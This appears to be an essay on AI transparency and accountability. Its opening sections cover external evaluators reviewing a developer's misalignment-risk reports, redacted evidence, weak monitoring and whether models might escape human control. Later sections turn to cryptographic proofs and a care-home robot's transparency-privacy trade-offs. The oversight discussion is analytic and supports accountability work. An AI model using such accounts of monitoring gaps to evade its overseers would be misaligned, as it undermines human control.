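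In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope also controls what is reported, though less visibly than a veto would, because assessors cannot report on what they are not allowed to examine.

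Selected readers can learn things that the public version of a report leaves out, as METR's review of October 2026 shows. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report of that August. They wrote under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the models might still have aims their makers did not intend. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

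The public therefore learned that the published evidence was too reassuring. But outsiders could not look at the examples and decide whether Jurkovic and colleagues had read them correctly, so anyone who thinks their reading was too harsh or too lenient has no way to argue the point.

The problem grew in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures that readers can see. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from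 all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Those figures alone would leave a reader unsure, and most of the evidence that might settle the matter is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. They also say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

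Even so, the private access exposed a difference in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Its private report put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate, so only someone with both versions could have noticed how much more certain it was than the private report.

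### A parliament asks to see the rest

The business committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote that the omitted material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

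The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted the case against publication but argued that it "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and MPs do not build AI models. The company has a reason to hesitate, since a committee is harder to bind to secrecy than a contractor, and parliamentary privilege would protect a member who read out a passage in a hearing. But a supervised reading of the document, without copies, would greatly reduce that risk, and White offered no such alternative in the letter. If the company always chooses who receives confidential information, qualified transparency leaves it in charge of its own oversight.

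### The unpublished American framework

In these cases the government wants to know a company's secrets, but the US government has also kept its own rules secret. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI, followed by a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies may release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

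The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request and then sued. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government produced 132 pages in September, nearly all of them blanked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

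The government could fairly argue for hiding the test questions, because a company that knew them would train its model to pass. An examination board likewise hides next summer's paper, but it still publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal. Without equivalent information about the AI tests, neither a developer whose model fails nor a court or voter can tell whether officials treated a competitor more leniently. Qualified transparency justifies keeping details about the regulated company confidential, but it does not justify hiding the standard that the company has to meet.

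### Who checks the people who are allowed to look?

The people selected to read disclosures need time and skill. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November study, which examined one question at one company, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. A regulator responsible for dozens of companies would need far more people, and would have to hire them from the same small pool as the companies. For example, among the Carnegie study's authors and advisers, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports.

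Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and keeps any authority it has only as long as Anthropic permits. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

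The criticism of METR's legal position is right, and only legislation could answer it. The criticism of its conduct is weaker. METR publicly disagreed with the company on several points in October and November, and it took no payment for the November study apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Money is a more obvious problem with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could lose Anthropic as a client and annoy it as a supplier. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. It adds in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators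 should see or how they should report it.

Recipients also have to keep the secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is still an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

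Even a competent, independent and discreet evaluator would give the public a verdict without the evidence behind it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is the wrong model for a young science. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends on judgement calls. Outsiders may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to form their own view of what the facts mean. Publishing the evidence also lets competing companies learn safety methods from each other, brings in scientists who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development, and lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

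The last of these benefits is the hardest to replace. If two evaluators both report "low risk" and publish nothing else, a company can hire the less careful one without hurting its reputation. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Having evaluators judge the redactions too would partly address the problem. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it had the full text and assessed the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but Anthropic was no longer the only one judging what needed to be redacted.

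### What a proof about a hidden model can establish

People can use cryptography to check some claims without trusting any reader. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using it to show that an institution applies the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. For the bank, this would take three steps.

First, the bank publishes a fingerprint of its scorecard,

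c = H(w, r),

where w stands for the points table, r is a long random number and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The bank can't later find a different table with the same fingerprint. The random number stops a rival from fingerprinting likely tables until one matches.

Second, when the bank refuses the woman, it sends her a zero-knowledge proof, a string of data that convinces the reader a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that

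there exist w and r such that H(w, r) = c and f(w, x) = 53,

where x stands for the facts about her and f adds up the points. Third, she or a consumer group runs a public program that accepts or rejects the proof. If it accepts, the 53 came from the table that the bank committed to in advance. The bank did not invent a stricter one for her.

The bank could also use the same technique to prove general properties of its table, such as that it gives no points for an applicant's sex, or that it predicts repayment correctly for at least 80% of a fixed set of past borrowers. This improves on an unsupported promise or a yearly audit because a proof can accompany every decision.

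But a proof covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. If the bank's records wrongly show a missed payment, the proof confirms that the bank did the sum correctly with a false number. A table that deducts 15 points for living in a poor district passes as easily as a fair one, and a table that ignores sex may still use something closely related to it. With a proof of consistent treatment, the woman doesn't have to trust the bank's arithmetic, but she still doesn't learn why she was refused or how to qualify next year.

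The time a proof takes is a further limit for large models, though not for a scorecard with four facts. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a small model by current standards.

Many of the questions that embedded evaluators study cannot be reduced to a formula to prove. METR judged how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research partly from some fifteen interviews with staff, and no proof system can check whether it interpreted them well. If METR had published a cryptographic fingerprint of its unredacted report in November, any committee that obtained the document later could at least confirm in seconds that nobody had altered it. People who had read the evidence and knew the field would still have to judge whether METR drew the right conclusion.

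## How should designers weigh transparency against other values?

Suppose a company is building a robot that patrols a care home at night and calls a nurse when a resident falls. The nurses want to know why it raised an alarm. If it misses a fall, the family and the investigators will want to know why. But the records needed to explain these events also describe frail people in their bedrooms. Limiting who can see the records eases this conflict, but the designers still have to decide what the robot should record.

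They have three designs, which detect falls equally well. The scores are illustrative and run from 0 to 10.

| | Video | Event log | Alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Pictures and sound, kept for a month | Distances and movements, kept for 24 hours, or longer after a fall | The time of each alarm |
| What it explains | Nothing | Each alarm, in a sentence such as "person on the floor for 20 seconds" | Nothing |
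| Who has access | The maker's staff | Nurses, the resident, relatives she names, investigators | Nurses |
| Transparency | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Ease of use | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Transparency here means how well people can find out why the robot did or didn't raise an alarm. A real team would first write separate requirements for nurses, families and investigators, as in an IEEE 7001 specification.

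### Narrowing the choice

The video design scores lower than the event log on all four values, so the designers can drop it without deciding how much each value matters. It records the most but explains little, because nobody in the home can open the recordings. Dropping it is safe only if the list of values is complete. If cameras detected more falls than distance sensors, for example, the video design would be better in one important respect, and the designers would have to keep it in the comparison.

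Next, the designers set minimum thresholds and will not accept a design that falls below any of them, however good it is otherwise. They require at least 4 for transparency, because the home must be able to tell whether the robot was working when someone fell. They also require at least 4 for privacy and 5 for security. The alarm-only design fails on transparency, so they add a log of when the robot was on, which room it was in and whether its sensors worked. The log raises the design's transparency to 4 and lowers its privacy to 8.

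A threshold needs a reason from outside the comparison, such as a law, a technical standard or a moral duty. Otherwise designers could set it wherever it favours the design they already like. Even a well-justified threshold can exclude a good design. When refrigerator makers had to replace ozone-destroying coolants in the 1990s, most ruled out flammable ones and preferred a strong greenhouse gas. Greenpeace then persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification body approved the refrigerator. The industry had defined safety as using a coolant that doesn't burn, but the relevant risk was that the whole appliance would explode, and engineers could keep that risk low.

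### How a small change in weights reverses the choice

Each of the two remaining designs is better in some respects. The team gives every value a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With the first set of weights below, the event log gets 0.35 × 8 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.40.

| | First weights | Second weights | Event log | Alarm only, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
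| Transparency | 35% | 30% | 8 | 4 |
| Privacy | 30% | 35% | 5 | 8 |
| Security | 20% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Ease of use | 15% | 15% | 6 | 7 |
| **Total, first weights** | | | **6.40** | **6.25** |
| **Total, second weights** | | | **6.25** | **6.45** |

Moving five percentage points of weight from transparency to privacy reverses the choice, and just over two would have been enough. With the first weights, lowering the event log's privacy score from 5 to 4 would also reverse it, and two careful people could easily disagree by that much. The calculation is still useful because it shows the team that the designs are nearly tied and that the outcome depends on how they weigh transparency against privacy. But the calculation alone is not enough to justify the team's choice.

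### Six methods and what they assume

In 2015 the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel compared six methods for dealing with conflicting values in design. The care-home team has already used two of them, thresholds and direct trade-offs.

| Method | What the team would do | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Put a price on every effect and choose the largest net benefit | Money can measure all the values |
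| Direct trade-offs | Decide how much privacy a gain in transparency is worth | A gain in one value can make up for a loss in another |
| Maximin | Choose the design whose worst score is highest | A 5 for privacy is comparable with a 4 for transparency |
| Minimum thresholds | Reject any design that falls below a set level | Each level has a justification of its own |
| Reasoned judgement | Work out why a value matters here and restate the requirement | The value allows more than one reasonable reading |
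| Innovation | Invent a design that does better on several values | Such a design is technically possible |

Cost-benefit analysis is the most demanding method because it requires putting a price on each value. A resident might pay only €5 a month to keep a log out of her room but want €20 a month to allow one, so the company could get the answer it prefers by choosing which question to ask. Maximin needs no weights because it picks the design whose worst score is highest. It selects the event log, whose worst score is 5, over the revised alarm-only design, whose worst is 4. But it would make the same choice even if the alarm-only design scored 10 on everything else, which seems unreasonable.

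The last two methods can remove a conflict instead of settling it. In the refrigerator case, the conflict went away largely because people understood safety better. In the Netherlands, a new kind of structure removed the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary with valuable tidal wildlife. Environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open except when a flood threatened, and engineers later built one.

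Van de Poel suggests combining the methods. Designers would first rule out whatever violates a clear moral obligation, then look for new options, and make direct trade-offs only between the remaining designs. By that standard, the care-home team should have completed the first two steps before it started calculating.

### Risk assessment and proportionality

Ethical risk assessment can show where a design needs improvement. BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, adapts the method from safety engineering. A design team lists ethical hazards, such as loss of privacy or misplaced trust, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm from each would be. It then chooses countermeasures and checks that they work. One hazard of the event log is that a son could see how often his mother goes to the toilet at night. The designers can prevent this by showing relatives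 only the entries about alarms and falls. The method is good at finding such problems, but it doesn't give designers a way to decide how much privacy to give up when a countermeasure would hide something that investigators need.

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compare five approaches to trade-offs between values. The crudest is to pick one dominant value and ignore the rest, which takes little effort and which they associate with "ethics washing". Another is to infringe a value deliberately and then limit the damage. For example, a bank might add face images to its login system to stop impostors and protect the images with extra security. A third approach maps how each component affects each value before anyone builds the system. Another is weighted scoring, but they warn that the scores and weights can be subjective,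 especially for things that are hard to measure.

The fifth approach, which comes from medical ethics, allows designers to override a value only if they meet six conditions. They need a stronger reason for the value they favour than for the one they override, a realistic chance of achieving their purpose, and no morally better alternative. They must also infringe the overridden value as little as possible, minimise the harmful effects, and treat everyone affected impartially. These conditions leave much to judgement, so two teams could meet them all and still choose different designs.

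The list closely resembles the proportionality test that many courts use to decide whether a public authority may restrict a right. A private company can apply the same four steps to the robot's 24-hour log:

1. *Legitimate aim.* The home wants to find out why the robot missed a fall, which is a good reason to keep records.
2. *Suitability.* The records must actually help. Movement data can show whether the robot detected someone on the floor.
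3. *Necessity.* No less intrusive measure would work equally well. The log fails this step. Staff look in on every resident at least every four hours, so they would discover a missed fall and save the data long before 24 hours had passed.
4. *Balance.* The benefit must justify the privacy that residents still lose.

The team therefore cuts the log to eight hours. This raises the event log's privacy score from 5 to 6 and removes nothing investigators are likely to need. The event log now scores higher under both sets of weights, by 6.70 to 6.25 under the first and 6.60 to 6.45 under the second. The real problem had been the log's length, which was three times what was necessary, rather than the weights the team was arguing about. The designs would still tie at 6.50 if all four weights were equal, however, so the choice remains open to dispute. Proportionality still ends with weighing values,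 but it requires designers to show that a loss of privacy is unavoidable before they call it worthwhile.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, teach engineers and ethics reviewers to work in a similar order. One of their examples is audit logs, which improve accountability but create privacy risks. Trainees first look for measures that serve several requirements at once, then justify any remaining trade-offs. The shorter log is such a measure, since it protects residents' privacy and leaves less data for an intruder to steal.

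### Can these values share one scale?

Many philosophers would object to the weighted totals even if everyone agreed on the weights. A woman's wish not to be monitored in her bedroom and her daughter's wish to know why her mother lay on the floor all night don't seem to be amounts of the same thing. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Some values even seem to rule out certain exchanges. For example, someone who would betray a friend for enough money has arguably not understood friendship.

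*The Specification Trap (2025)* raises this objection to attempts to give AI systems a fixed set of values. When no option is best in every respect, a system must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or leave each decision to a person. The paper rejects leaving each decision to a person because this "does not scale". That is a serious problem for a system that makes millions of decisions, but a much smaller one for a design team with months to decide how one product will keep its records.

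If the team ranks the designs on each value instead of scoring them, the objection still applies. Suppose three designs rank A, B, C on transparency, B, C, A on privacy and C, A, B on security. Then A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no design beats both of the others. A 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method that uses only rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

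The best reply is that people can compare things without a common unit. Almost anyone would agree that live video from a bathroom is a greater intrusion than a note that the robot's battery was low. They would also agree that the note is worth keeping if it explains why the robot missed a fall.

For closer cases, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a relation called parity, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. If the event log and the alarm-only design were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But someone torn between them would probably still be torn if the log were ten minutes shorter. Chang argues that when reasons don't settle the choice, people can rationally commit to one option. The home could decide, for instance, to be a place that always explains what went wrong.

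This reply answers the charge that choosing between such values must be irrational, but it doesn't justify scoring designs to two decimal places. A lead of 6.60 to 6.45 is no evidence that one design is better. The scores are useful for finding designs that are worse than another in every respect and for showing which judgements the outcome depends on.

Experimental evidence also counts against looking for one permanent set of weights. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance (2026)*, people's choices between values depended on the scenario rather than on a fixed ranking. Some participants changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which suggests that they were nearly indifferent. People also took longer on the choices where more participants switched. A design team could run the same check by asking people each question twice, with the options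 reversed the second time.

### Whose weights should count?

If a company alone decides how to weigh transparency against privacy, it decides how much of other people's privacy to give up. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI practitioners have the same priorities as the public. They surveyed 743 Americans chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 practitioners, and analysed 516, 607 and 140 responses respectively after removing people who failed attention checks.

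When asked to choose the five most important of 12 values, 76% of the public included safety, and more than 60% included performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did. In specific situations, they also rated the importance of transparency 0.09 lower than the public did on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for differences such as gender and age. When safety and transparency conflicted, all three groups put safety first, more strongly for a medical system than for a bank's.

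These results give designers reason to be wary of relying on their own intuitions, but they don't show how much weight each value should get in the care home. Jakesch and colleagues never asked people to choose between transparency and privacy, and their scenarios didn't include robots. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical.

Newer studies differ on how highly practitioners rank transparency. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four. Transparency ranked relatively high in two and relatively low in the others, probably because the surveys differed in context and sampling. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), practitioners are more optimistic about AI than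 the public is.

Practitioners may not think in terms of weighted values. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents to respond to three business dilemmas and explain their answers. Most participants rarely mentioned any of the 12 values that Jakesch and colleagues had used. Some reasoned from what customers want and the law allows, some from technical safeguards and human oversight, and some from moral responsibility. In the care home, the first group might let the manager choose the log settings, the second might require a nurse to confirm every entry, and the third might ask what residents are owed. The study is too small to show how common each approach is, but it suggests that a team should include people who reason differently.

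Asking a chatbot for the weights is a poor substitute for asking the people who will live with the robot, even when a team is short of time. *Are We Aligned? (2025)* put similar questions to language models, which also favoured safety over transparency. On average, their answers were slightly closer to those of practitioners than of the public. But the comparison was with an American survey, which may not reflect the views of the people who will live with a particular robot.

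Residents have the strongest claim, because the robot records their lives. Nurses should have a say in how easy it is to use, and families and investigators in what they need to know after a fall. But a majority shouldn't be able to vote away one resident's basic privacy, which is a good reason to set the thresholds before anyone discusses weights. Where possible, the designers can avoid a collective decision by letting each resident switch off the log in her own room. Jakesch and colleagues suggest a sensible use of wider opinion, which is to ask practitioners to justify choices that go against commonly held preferences. They don't think agreement alone can justify a design.

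### Negotiating with a toy

People who have never met a care robot find it difficult to discuss how much weight each value should get. *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, by Menon, Carta and colleagues, describes a workshop called EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems), meant to make these discussions easier. Its main tool looks like a Jenga block with sliding bars through it. Each bar stands for two competing principles, such as obeying the user and protecting her health, and participants slide it to show where they think the balance should lie.

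Before the workshop, the developers describe the robot in plain language and list relevant principles. Teams of four to ten then invent situations in which two principles conflict, such as a user who wants privacy in a slippery bathroom but may need help there. In the second phase, the teams swap situations. Each team agrees on what the robot should do and identifies changes that would make the team accept a different answer. Teams earn two points for agreeing and three for finding such changes, which encourages people to look beyond their first preference.

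Menon and colleagues tried the workshop with fewer than 20 people. Participants without a background in robotics rated their understanding of the ethical issues at 2.6 out of 5 beforehand and 3.8 afterwards, while those with one went from 3.4 to 4.2. These are self-ratings, and 93% of the participants had a background in design, so the pilot provides little evidence about care-home residents. Teams used the toy for 45% of the first phase but hardly touched it in the second, when they negotiated priorities. The pilot also didn't cover transparency. The organisers left out the closest principle, that a robot should not try to deceive, because it was too complex.

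People who can't or don't want to attend a workshop can use a digital version with filmed scenes and on-screen sliders. In a trial, again with fewer than 20 people, 80% found it easy to use. Menon and colleagues intend it partly for elderly and frail users, but they recruited through their own contacts and collected no personal information, so the trial doesn't show whether such users could manage it.

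### What the designers should write down

Someone who studies the finished robot can learn how it works but not why the company thought that design was good enough, a gap in transparency that Felzmann and colleagues also point out. Sanderson and colleagues therefore want designers to document each trade-off and their reasons for it. For the care-home robot, the record might read:

> We chose the event log with an eight-hour memory because nurses need to know why an alarm sounded, and after a missed fall someone has to find out what the robot detected. We rejected continuous video because the event log was better on all four values we compared. The alarm-only design protects privacy better, but after a missed fall it could show only that the robot was working. The log shows when residents get up at night. We cut its memory from 24 hours to eight because staff check every resident at least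 every four hours. Relatives see only alarms and falls, and residents can switch the log off in their own rooms. Eight residents, five nurses and four relatives discussed the weights of the values with us. Two residents still prefer the alarm-only design, which would have scored highest if we had lowered the weight of transparency from 35% to less than 27.5% and added the difference to privacy. The head of product is responsible for this decision. We will review it after six months, or sooner if anyone uses the log for another purpose, such as monitoring staff.

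The two dissenting residents and the 27.5% are the most valuable parts of the record, because a later reader can see from them how easily the decision could have gone the other way. A company will be tempted to leave them out. Deng and colleagues report a related worry among practitioners, that documentation can become a compliance exercise with little reflection.

### Is there evidence that these methods improve designs?

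There is very little evidence that methods for weighing transparency against other values lead to better products. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a company has adopted a method, but not whether its products would have been worse without it. Sanderson and colleagues compare their five approaches by argument and don't test them on a product. The EETAS pilot measured what participants thought of the workshop, and no developer changed a robot because of it. Menon and colleagues plan a larger workshop with a real prototype to find out whether users' preferences can influence development.

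The refrigerator and the Dutch barrier are better evidence in one respect, because people built them. They show that a conflict between values can shrink when someone rethinks a requirement or invents a new option. But outside pressure played a large part in both cases, from Greenpeace for the refrigerator and from environmentalists and fishermen for the barrier, so they don't show that a team following van de Poel's list would have had the same ideas.

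Designers can justify some of the steps without experiments. If the scores are right and the list of values is complete, dropping a design that scores worse than another on every value cannot remove the best one. Checking whether a small change in weights reverses the result takes a few minutes and can't make the design worse. Workshops and full risk assessments take much more time, so their benefits need testing. A researcher could give 20 teams the same brief for a care-home robot, randomly assign half of them to use one of these methods, and ask residents and accident investigators to judge the designs without knowing which teams had used the method.

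The training sessions that Prégent and Grinbaum describe suggest that designers may lack the time to weigh transparency against other values. Groups have 90 minutes to identify the ethical issues in a case, match them to standard requirements and choose countermeasures. They discuss tensions between the requirements only if time remains.
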